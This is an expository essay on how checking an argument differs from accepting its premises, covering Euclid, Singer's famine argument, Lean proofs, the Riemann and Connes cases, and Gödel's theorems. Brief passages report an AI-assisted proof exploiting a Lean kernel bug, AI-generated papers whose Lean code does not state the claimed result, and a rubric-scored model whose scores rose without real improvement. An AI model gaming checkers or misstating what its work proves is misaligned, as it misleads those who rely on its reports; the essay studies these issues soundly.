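# Proof checking and premise acceptance in mathematics and ethics

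## What is the difference between checking an argument and accepting its premises?

An argument has premises, the statements it starts from, and a conclusion that should follow from them. Mathematicians and moral philosophers both work by argument. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, traces the comparison between the two subjects back to Plato, who compared knowledge of mathematics with knowledge of the Good. John Locke and several other early modern philosophers thought the two subjects were closely alike. Gill, in *Morality is not like mathematics*, argues that neither their arguments nor more recent ones establish this similarity.

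Checking whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises is separate from coming to believe those premises. In 1998, the philosopher James Rachels contrasted mathematics, which has proofs, with ethics, which he said has nothing of the kind. His contrast looks different depending on which of these two activities he had in mind.

### Two arguments in numbered steps

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes (whole numbers greater than 1 that have no divisors except 1 and themselves) is more than two thousand years old. In modern wording it goes like this:

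1. Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor.
2. Any finite list of primes has a product, N, which every prime on the list divides, and there is a next number, N + 1.
3. A number that divides both N and N + 1 also divides the difference between them, which is 1.
4. No prime divides 1.
5. Take any finite list of primes. By step 1, some prime g divides N + 1.
6. If g were on the list, it would divide N too (step 2), and so it would divide 1 (step 3), which no prime does (step 4). So g is not on the list.
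7. So every finite list of primes leaves out at least one prime, and there are infinitely many primes.

The first four steps are the premises, though a fuller treatment would prove them too. A reader can check the rest without trusting Euclid or having any intuition about primes. People often misremember the proof as showing that N + 1 is itself prime, a mistake a careful checker would catch. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509 and therefore not prime. Step 5 needs only a prime divisor of N + 1, such as 59 in this case.

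The moral example comes from Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an essay he wrote while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Its core fits into four steps:

1. It is bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
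3. People in affluent countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to famine relief, and the giving costs them nothing of comparable moral importance.
4. So people in affluent countries ought to give to famine relief.

This argument is also valid, but only because of the second half of step 3. If the step said only that giving prevents suffering, the conclusion would not follow, because the giver might suffer an equally serious loss, and the principle in step 2 does not cover that case. A reader can find and fix this gap without having any opinion about famine.

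Singer checks an argument for giving less in the same way. Its premises are that if everyone in my circumstances gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees, and that I have no reason to give more than others in my circumstances. Its conclusion is that I need give no more than £5. Singer accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the first premise is hypothetical and the conclusion is not. It follows only that I would owe no more than £5 if everyone else gave £5, but not everyone will.

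If each step of an argument follows, a critic who dislikes the conclusion has to dispute a premise. Singer accepts that his conclusion stands, however strange it looks, unless someone rejects his principle or shows that his arguments are unsound. He supports the principle with the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by ought to pull out even though it means getting muddy clothes. He also offers a weaker version of the principle, which says that people ought to prevent something *very* bad when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant.

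The philosopher John Arthur attacked both versions. Against the weaker one, he questioned the phrase "morally significant". Singer concedes in a postscript that someone could think being fashionably dressed is morally significant without being obviously irrational, and the weaker principle then demands little of that person. Against the stronger one, Arthur held that people may give their own interests extra weight because those interests are theirs. Singer thinks this conflicts with the impartiality that moral judgement involves. Neither objection is about whether step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3.

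Euclid's proof also has a few critics who reject its premises. Clarke-Doane reports that the mathematician Edward Nelson rejected the principle that every natural number has a successor. Nelson also rejected mathematical induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all natural numbers have it. Euclid's second step uses the successor principle, and the usual proof of his first step uses induction. So Nelson can decline to accept the theorem without finding a faulty inference.

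### Valid, sound, formal

Logicians distinguish between valid and sound arguments. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are all true, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with an argument that all toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that toasters are therefore time-travel devices. This argument is valid because it has the form "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", which is valid whatever the letters stand for. Most logicians hold that validity depends on form alone, which is why a checker doesn't need to know anything about toasters. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so a flaw in Singer's reasoning would not show that the rich may keep their money.

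An *axiom* is a statement that mathematicians use in proofs without proving it, so the ultimate premises of a proof are axioms. The usual axioms are those of ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), a short list of statements about sets, or collections. The first one listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* is that sets with the same elements are equal. Mathematicians can express virtually all their concepts and results in terms of sets (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Set Theory*), so in principle almost any proof can start from these axioms.

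Strictly speaking, a proof establishes that *if* the axioms are true, then so is the theorem. Clarke-Doane points out that a moral philosopher could do the same by calling some moral statements axioms and deducing things from them. This would not settle whether those axioms deserve the same standing as mathematical ones.

Most published proofs are not written out in full from the axioms. According to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), a proof in practice is a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader, and mathematicians defend this habit by saying that they could keep expanding any step until they reached the axioms. The result would be a *formal proof*, which Hales defines in *Formal Proof* as a proof in which someone has checked every logical inference back to the axioms, with no step left to intuition.

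The difference matters even for Euclid. His first proposition, the construction of an equilateral triangle, relies on two circles crossing, and Hales notes that Euclid's axioms do not guarantee that they do. Checking an ordinary proof can also take a long time. Hales mentions one by Frederick Almgren that fills 1,728 pages, which he thought he would be lucky to get through in a year.

### Cheap to check, expensive to find

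A formal proof can be checked mechanically. Each line has to be an axiom, a theorem already proved, or the result of applying one of a few fixed rules to earlier lines. A typical rule allows a step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The checker (nowadays a program) compares symbols, so what P is about makes no difference.

The time it takes to check a formal proof grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. The reason is especially clear in Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, because its checkers do almost nothing but substitution. Each step cites an earlier theorem and lists what to put in place of that theorem's variables, and the program confirms that the result matches. Since the proof contains the substitutions, the program never has to search for them, and *Arithmetic in Metamath, Case Study* (2015) identifies proof length as the main limit on speed. *Metamath Zero*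 (Carneiro, 2019) describes a successor system that checked a library of more than 34,000 proofs from the ZFC axioms in about 195 milliseconds.

Finding a proof is a different kind of task from checking one. Suppose there were only ten possible moves at each step, far fewer than there really are. A proof of 100 steps would then be one of 10^100 possible sequences. The checker has to go through the 100 steps of one sequence, while the person looking for the proof has to find that sequence among all the others. Good mathematicians don't search blindly, but they have no method that always works.

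The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, is the extreme case. The Clay Mathematics Institute dates it to 1859, and a proof was released in November 2026. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) timed one independent checker at 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another at just under 28 minutes on 80.

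The P versus NP problem is the general form of the question of whether finding a proof must be so much harder than checking one. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a computer can *check* within such a bound. Whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a given length is an NP problem, with the proof as the certificate. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, observes that a practical method for solving all NP problems would let a computer find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no such method exists. Cook adds that the method would also let a computer design aircraft wings, devise physical theories and compose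 music, provided that someone can supply an efficient way of recognising a good result, which is the difficulty in ethics.

The *generator–verifier gap* is the amount by which recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. It varies widely between tasks, and it can vanish or reverse. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives Sudoku as an example of a large gap. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no gap, because checking the sum means doing it again. The gap reverses for a claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli, because testing it takes years while proposing it takes a moment.

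In *The Future of Facts*, the AI researchers Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between producing something and judging it: factual (a name is easier to recognise than to recall), computational (as with proofs) and aesthetic (readers who could never write like Shakespeare can tell that he is good). Moral argument is not on their list, and it isn't obvious where it would go.

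Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt and picks the one it judges best. Let V(N) be the average quality of the answers it picks, and G the average quality of a single answer. The model has a gap if V(N) − G > 0 for some N. They tested two models of different sizes on short stories and found a gap from N = 2 that widened as N grew and was larger for the larger model.

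The definition needs a measure of quality that is independent of the model that picks. In the story experiment, Motwani and colleagues used a stronger model's verdicts. For a formal proof, the measure is the output of a proof checker. Anyone who wanted to measure the gap for moral arguments would first have to specify an independent way to judge their quality.

### The no-gap argument

Singer's four steps take a minute to check, and philosophers were still arguing over the second of them years after he published it. Generalise from that, and the result is a pessimistic argument about ethics as a whole:

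1. A good moral argument is a sound one: it is valid and its premises are true.
2. In ethics, people can check only validity. They have no comparable procedure for checking moral premises.
3. The difficulty of a moral argument, for its author and its judge alike, lies in the premises.
4. Where people have no procedure for checking a premise, judging whether it is true is as hard as finding a true one in the first place.
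5. So a good moral argument is no easier to recognise than to find, and ethics has no generator–verifier gap.

People who state this argument informally tend to leave out step 4. Like the second half of Singer's step 3, it is needed for the conclusion to follow. Once it is included, anyone who thinks ethics does have a gap must reject at least one of the first four steps.

The answer matters to people who have to judge the moral reasoning of AI systems. Wei claims in the "verifier's law" that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The first condition Wei lists for verifiability is that everyone agrees what a good solution looks like. Where people don't agree, developers often have another model score the answers against a list of criteria. Motwani and colleagues trained a story-writing model this way. Its scores climbed steadily, but its stories did not consistently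 improve in comparisons with the original model's. If good moral arguments are easier to recognise than to find, people can hope to supervise a system that is better at ethics than they are. If the no-gap argument is right, they would have to be roughly as good at ethics as the system, and they could easily accept a valid argument from a false but attractive premise.

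## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

The no-gap argument relies on a contrast with mathematics, where a program can check a proof down to its axioms. That check is extremely reliable, but it covers less than the phrase "machine-checked proof" suggests, because somebody still has to decide whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians wanted.

### How a proof assistant works

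A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The home page of Lean, the proof assistant used for the Riemann proof, displays a version of Euclid's theorem that includes a proof of Euclid's first premise, that every number n greater than 1 has a prime divisor. If n is prime, it is its own prime divisor. If n is not prime, some smaller number k greater than 1 divides it, and any prime divisor of k also divides n.

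Several steps of this proof consist of little more than the word `grind`, which starts a search program that fills in the details. Lean has many such programs, called tactics. They are long and complicated and probably contain mistakes, but users don't have to trust them. A tactic has to produce a proof with every step spelled out. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks that proof by applying the rules of logic one at a time. If `grind` has a bug, it may find no proof, or produce a broken one that the kernel rejects.

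The kernel works like a type checker, the part of a programming language that stops a programmer from adding a number to a word. In Lean, every statement is a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When someone applies this function to a proof of P, the kernel only has to confirm that the input has type P.

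Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics usually needs three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same thing, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, picks an object from any collection that isn't empty. An author can skip part of a proof by writing `sorry`, but the omission shows up on the list as an extra axiom.

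### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis bears on the primes through the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. It holds that all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics), they used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post of nine days earlier:

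1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers.

Sutherland's printout of the axioms listed only the usual three.

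The formal statement is two lines long. For every complex number s, if zeta is 0 at s, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The second condition excludes the trivial zeros. The third is there because zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

Without the minus sign, the statement would cover the zero at −2, whose real part is not 1/2, so it would be false and nobody could prove it. A more dangerous mistake would be to cover only numbers with real part greater than 1. Zeta has no zeros there, so the statement would be true and fairly easy to prove, and the kernel would accept a proof that established almost nothing. However, experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the actual statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in print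 more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have changed it to fit the proof.

The other risk is a faulty kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. These details come from the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not share the bug. But the developers of Lean (2026) noted that nanoda had a separate bug, and that Kumar had demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both at once. In September the developers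 of Lean (2026) fixed three more such problems, which they had found by having AI attack the kernel.

Several checkers, written by different groups of programmers in different languages, checked the Riemann proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, given set theory. The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original could not tamper with. A false step is very unlikely to have got past all of them.

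### Validity, fidelity and significance

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people conflate when they call a proof "verified": whether the proof follows, which the kernel settles; whether the formal statement means what the informal one meant (*fidelity*); and whether the result is new and matters to the field. A Lean proof that 2 + 2 = 4 passes the first two tests but fails the third.

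Even a short formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Xena gives a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Sometimes the file contains a different theorem altogether. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean theorems, and in about 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary from the same paper, and OpenAI had never said otherwise.

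Careful people make such mistakes too. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger fraction of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Hales led a project to prove this formally, using a version about the density inside a ball of radius r, with an error term c/r. Kallel and El Louadi report that in 2017 N. Scharf noticed a misplaced quantifier. Hales had shown that for every packing there is a constant c for which the density is at most π/√18 + c/r. The intended claim was that one constant c works for every packing. If c can differ between packings, there may be no useful bound that holds for all packings at a given radius. The traditional conjecture still follows, because for any one packing c/r approaches zero as r grows. The kernel could not detect the error because both versions are well-formed statements.

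A successful proof is itself some evidence that the formal statement matches the intended one. Xena makes this point about a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no human is known to have checked carefully. If the definitions had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a successful proof does not rule out an extra group on the list, which would make the theorem weaker than intended without making the proof fail.

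### Can a machine check fidelity?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that a machine can't check, even in principle, that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. The machine can only compare formal objects, so it needs a formal version of Q, called S′. It may then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but whether S′ means the same as Q is the original problem again. They conclude that this regress always stops at a human who judges that some formal text has the right meaning.

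The argument shows that no kernel can *prove* fidelity, but not that the judge must be human. A language model can compare the English with the Lean and judge whether they match, without first translating the English into a formal statement. Like an expert's verdict, the model's isn't a derivation. Kallel and El Louadi object that automatic translation has been scored only against pairings of English and formal statements that humans chose, and so cannot certify a new one. That is true, but nothing certifies a human expert's verdict on a new pairing either. Experiments are needed to find out how often models and experts get this wrong.

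Some methods also make the judgement easier. If two people formalise Q independently and Lean proves their versions equivalent, any mistake would have to occur in both. Authors can test a definition on familiar cases, such as checking that 7 comes out prime and 1 does not. They can also pose a new conjecture directly in Lean, so that it has no older informal question to match, though people may still ask whether it captures what they cared about. All of these methods still require some judgement, and the kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement.

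### Ten results and 218 definitions

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated solutions to ten problems, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *reasoning walkthroughs* cover topics including sphere packing, error-correcting codes and lower bounds on the size of arithmetic circuits. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements at 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proofs, which make up more than 99.7% of the material.

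The remainder is harder to read than its size suggests. The twelve statement files contain 218 local definitions, which are written in the files themselves rather than taken from Mathlib. One result, about finding the lattice point closest to a given point, comes with its own Turing machines and its own definition of NP. A reader has to compare each of these definitions with the standard one. The Riemann statement, by contrast, imports only Mathlib. Kallel and El Louadi admit that bytes are a crude measure of effort and that their count treats easy and hard definitions alike. OpenAI labels the files "agent-reviewed" in its own records, so a human expert may never have checked the statements.

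They conclude that if a certified result costs g to produce and a competent reading of its statement takes a hours, a field with a given budget and H expert hours can produce budget/g results but read the statements of only H/a of them. AI pushes g towards zero (OpenAI reported less than $2,000 of computing per problem), while H and a do not change. Mathematicians also used to check the statement in passing when they read a proof line by line, and they lose that extra check when a kernel checks the proof instead.

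The weak point is the assumption that *a* stays fixed. For the Riemann hypothesis, *a* was close to zero because experts had already read the formal statement. It is high where authors write their own definitions, which they sometimes have to do. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet include the necessary concepts.

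### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results led to a public quarrel. A group is a set, such as the rotations of a cube, with an operation that combines its elements and can always be undone. Mathematicians can build an algebra from a group, called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes yield the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that a group meeting two conditions never shares its algebra with a different group that also meets them. The first condition is called ICC. Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, defines an ICC group as an infinite group in which every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), restricts how the group can act on Hilbert spaces, which are spaces of vectors, often with infinitely many dimensions.

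OpenAI's model found a counterexample. Zhou (2026) explains the idea in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*. Binary arithmetic roughly illustrates it. Two-digit binary numbers can be added with carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 10, or without, so that 01 + 01 = 00. These rules make two different groups out of the same four points. The algebra in OpenAI's construction depends on how another group moves the points, not on how they are added. So the two full groups have the same algebra, although one contains elements of order four and the other does not.

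Within a day, J. L. Nielsen claimed in a critique that one of the groups meets neither condition. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Nielsen traced the construction through all 37,000 lines of OpenAI's code and wrote the objections in Lean as well. The objections compiled, so Lean had accepted both a refutation of the conjecture and a refutation of that refutation. Unless Lean is broken, the English description of at least one of the two files must be wrong, and the kernel cannot determine which.

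Kallel and El Louadi found that OpenAI's formal statement does include the ICC condition, with the standard definition. But they thought reading the statement could not settle the dispute, which was over whether OpenAI's lemmas about ICC apply to the group in the construction. If the lemmas didn't apply, the kernel would have rejected the step that used them. It also doesn't matter whether the group is the one in OpenAI's explanatory notes, since any group with the listed properties refutes the conjecture. A reader therefore has only the definitions left to check.

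Kallel and El Louadi flag one of these for an expert to examine. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes, and the file defines property (T) using only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. This restriction makes no difference for a countable group. Any vector and its images under the group span a space small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe, so larger universes add no new cases to test. Checking this takes only a few lines, but it requires knowing both the mathematics and Lean.

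The critique did not hold up well. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory, and Nielsen's institute seemed to exist only as a website. But Kallel and El Louadi still described the dispute as unresolved at the end of August, and on 13 September the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the critique's abstract, which claims that the conjecture "remains open".

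By December 2026, the disproof of the conjecture no longer depended on OpenAI's file. Zhou had built a different counterexample with the help of another OpenAI model. A draft was ready before OpenAI's announcement, and other mathematicians had commented on it. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, on Anthropic's website, presents another counterexample. Weisstein's encyclopedia entry lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI.

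Another of the ten results attracted an expert reader more easily, and its file has only three local definitions. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recalls waking up to emails asking what he thought of OpenAI's solution to a long-standing problem in group theory. He saw that his own work with Gábor Kun played a decisive part in it, and within days he was explaining the ideas online. The shortage of readers that Kallel and El Louadi describe is real, but it seems to affect some results much more than others.

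### Is trust in proofs social?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had raised a broader doubt in 1979. As Kallel and El Louadi summarise it, they held that a theorem becomes reliable because people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and that formal verifications of computer programs cannot earn the same trust because they are too long and unreadable for anyone to do this with them. In 1988 James Fetzer added that a formal verification relates formal objects to each other, so it cannot establish that a formal model matches a physical machine, because that match is not a formal relation. Kallel and El Louadi's regress is the same argument as Fetzer's, made about the meaning of a mathematical question instead of the behaviour of a machine.

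Defenders of formal proof reply that checking creates trust. de Moura (2025), who created Lean, argues that it removes a "trust bottleneck" and opens up collaboration. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) makes the more practical argument that Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking that turns up one error after another. OpenAI's October release offers some support, since Xena reports that three of its papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none came with Lean code.

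The Riemann proof counts against the 1979 argument as it stands. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in 17 million lines within a day, when nobody could have read more than a small fraction of them. But this was still a social process, because experts had examined the statement, dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, and outsiders had contributed their own checkers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that trust depends on people reading and doubting things, but wrong that people have to read the proof itself. The communities were still looking forward to reading it for a different reason, to learn *why* the theorem is true.

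Enthusiasts for formal proof also worry about unread material. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large formalisation effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do "lasting damage".

The arguments over Kepler and Connes were about what a few lines of formal text mean, not about axioms. Mathematicians have to judge that meaning before anyone can ask whether the axioms are true. This judgement is fairly easy for them because specialists largely agree about what "packing" and "property (T)" are supposed to mean. Philosophers who put moral arguments into a proof assistant have to make the same judgement about "ought", but they agree much less about what it means.

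## Can mathematicians know that their axioms are consistent?

Axioms are *consistent* if no contradiction follows from them. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof checker working from inconsistent axioms would accept a proof of any statement. A contradiction in the axioms would be more serious than the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, which was in a program and which programmers could fix. Mathematicians have used inconsistent axioms before.

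### Frege and Russell

In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a work that derived arithmetic from a few basic laws. His fifth law says that two concepts have the same extension (roughly, the set of things they apply to) exactly when they apply to the same things. It looks harmless, but together with Frege's definitions it implies that every condition determines a set. On 16 June 1902, with Frege's second volume in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him of a problem. Writing x ∈ y for "x is a member of y" and x ∉ y for its denial, the contradiction takes three lines:

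1. For every condition, there is a set whose members are exactly the things that meet it.
2. So there is a set R such that, for every x, x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x.
3. Let x be R itself. Then R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*, Frege replied that his fifth law was false and hastily added an appendix with a repair, which also failed.

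The mistake was in a premise that an excellent logician had thought safe, and Russell exposed it by deriving a contradiction from it. So the second step of the no-gap argument, that people can check only validity in ethics, is a little too strong. They can also check whether moral premises contradict each other. This test can only reject premises, though, and it rejects them as a group, without showing which one is false.

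Ernst Zermelo's 1908 axioms avoid Russell's contradiction by allowing a condition to select members only from a set that already exists. Given a set A, let R be the set of members of A that are not members of themselves. Russell's reasoning then shows only that R is not a member of A. Since A can be any set, it follows that no set contains everything. Avoiding Russell's contradiction doesn't show that the axioms lead to no others.

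### Hilbert's plan

In the early 1920s, David Hilbert proposed to write all of mathematics as a formal system and then to prove, by what he called *finitary* methods, that no derivation in it ends in a contradiction. A derivation is a finite string of symbols even when it is about infinite sets. Hilbert thought that simple reasoning about finite strings, such as the reasoning that 11 followed by 111 gives the same string as 111 followed by 11, was beyond doubt. If such reasoning could establish consistency, mathematicians could go on using infinite sets without having to answer the critics who distrusted them.

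Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, shows how to prove consistency for a very small system, the arithmetic of particular numbers without the words "all" and "some". Anyone can calculate whether a statement in this system is true. The axioms are all true, and the only rule of inference leads from truths to truths, so nobody can derive the false statement that 0 is not equal to 0.

For ordinary arithmetic, Hilbert proposed turning any derivation of a simple equation into one in the small system. He would put guesses in place of expressions that require a search through all the numbers, then correct the guesses until every line was true. In 1928 Hilbert said that his collaborators had done this for number theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* reports that John von Neumann later found a flaw in the proof.

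### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel announced the first of his incompleteness theorems in September 1930. They apply to any system F of axioms and rules for which a program can tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the other conditions:

1. First theorem: if F is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic (seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication), then there is a statement in F's language that F can neither prove nor refute.
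2. Second theorem: if F is consistent and contains somewhat more arithmetic, including a limited form of induction, then F cannot prove Con(F), the standard arithmetical statement of F's consistency.

Logicians call a statement *independent* of a set of axioms if the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Adding the statement as a new axiom makes it provable, but if the enlarged system is consistent, the first theorem applies to it too and gives another independent statement. The theorem does not apply to systems that contain too little arithmetic. For example, Alfred Tarski showed that a standard formal version of Euclidean geometry can prove or refute every statement in its language.

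Gödel's proof gives every formula and every derivation a code number. The claim that p codes a proof in F of the formula with code s is then a claim about numbers, and for any particular p and s, F can confirm or refute it by calculation. Con(F) becomes the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel constructed a statement G for which F proves this equivalence: G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F. The rest is short:

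1. Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and F can confirm this by calculation.
2. So F proves that G has a proof. By the equivalence, F also proves that G is false.
3. F is therefore inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

Showing that F doesn't *refute* G requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Roughly, F must not prove that a number with some checkable property exists when there is no such number. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough if a different statement replaces G.

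The second theorem comes from carrying out these three steps inside F. They are elementary enough for F to prove that if Con(F) holds, then G has no proof in F. By the equivalence, F therefore proves Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G. But a consistent F does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(F).

Even if F could prove Con(F), the proof would reassure nobody, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. But F's inability to prove Con(F) undermined Hilbert's plan to establish the consistency of strong systems by weaker means. If F includes those means, it proves everything they prove, so they can't prove Con(F) either. Since about 1934 nearly everyone has accepted that Hilbert's finitary methods all fit inside *Peano arithmetic* (PA), which is Robinson arithmetic plus induction for every property that its language can express.

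### Consistency proofs after Gödel

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't rule out proving Peano arithmetic (PA) consistent in another system. The proof is easy in ZFC, because the natural numbers form a set, PA's axioms are true of them, and the rules of logic preserve truth. But ZFC assumes much more than PA, so someone who seriously doubts PA is unlikely to be reassured by this proof.

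Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof assumes much less. It gives a procedure that simplifies any PA derivation of a basic equation, one step at a time, until the derivation is too simple to end in a contradiction. The hard part is showing that the procedure always stops. Gentzen gave each derivation a weight that decreases with every step, so he needed an ordering in which no sequence of weights can decrease forever.

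Zach illustrates this with pairs of natural numbers, ordered by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. So (2, 1) is above (1, 1000). When the first number falls, the second can jump to any size. Every descent still ends, because the first number can fall only finitely many times, and the second can fall only finitely many times between those falls. Gentzen's weights are also finite expressions, but their ordering is much longer. Ordinals measure the length of such orderings. The natural numbers have length ω, the pairs ω², and Gentzen's weights ε₀, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

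PA can prove that descents end for each ordinal below ε₀, given a natural notation for it, but not for ε₀ itself, since it would then prove its own consistency. Gentzen called the principle he needed "indisputable". William Tait has argued that finitary reasoning stops at ω^ω, which is much lower. Zach thinks that mathematicians bring infinite reasoning back in when they justify Gentzen's principle, even though every object in the proof is finite. Gentzen showed exactly what a believer in PA's consistency has to accept beyond elementary reasoning, but his proof still depends on that assumption.

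Most other results are *relative* consistency proofs, which show that one theory is consistent if another is. Hilbert gave such a proof for geometry in the 1890s by interpreting points as pairs of real numbers, so that any contradiction in geometry would become a contradiction about real numbers. A famous later example, mentioned in Ash and Clarke-Doane's *Intuition and Observation*, is that if ZFC is consistent, it remains so when mathematicians add either the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, or its negation.

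Such proofs let logicians rank theories by *consistency strength*. Theory T is at least as strong as theory S if weak, uncontroversial arithmetic proves that if T is consistent, so is S. PA ranks below ZFC, and ZFC ranks below its extensions by "large cardinal" axioms, which assert that enormous infinite sets exist. The ranking has no top, because adding Con(T) to T gives a stronger theory, so long as the result is consistent. Anyone who trusts that a theory is consistent can also trust that every theory ranked below it is, so doubts about one theory should extend to every theory above it.

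### Can arithmetic prove its consistency in another sense?

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. Con(PA), the formula that expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA), means that for all x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, but also of structures that contain extra, infinite elements after all the ordinary numbers. In some of these structures, an infinite element satisfies the formula for being the code of such a proof. No real derivation has an infinite code, so Artemov argues that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the one Hilbert wanted proved.

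Artemov replaces that single sentence with an endless series of statements that 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, that 1 does not code one, and so on. PA can prove the whole series by a *selector proof*, which consists of a computable function that produces a PA proof of each statement and one finite PA proof that the function always succeeds. To build the function, Artemov measures how complex the formulas in a given derivation are, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and shows that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it isn't one of the lines. These proofs don't combine into a proof of Con(PA) because PA has no single definition of truth that covers all its formulas.

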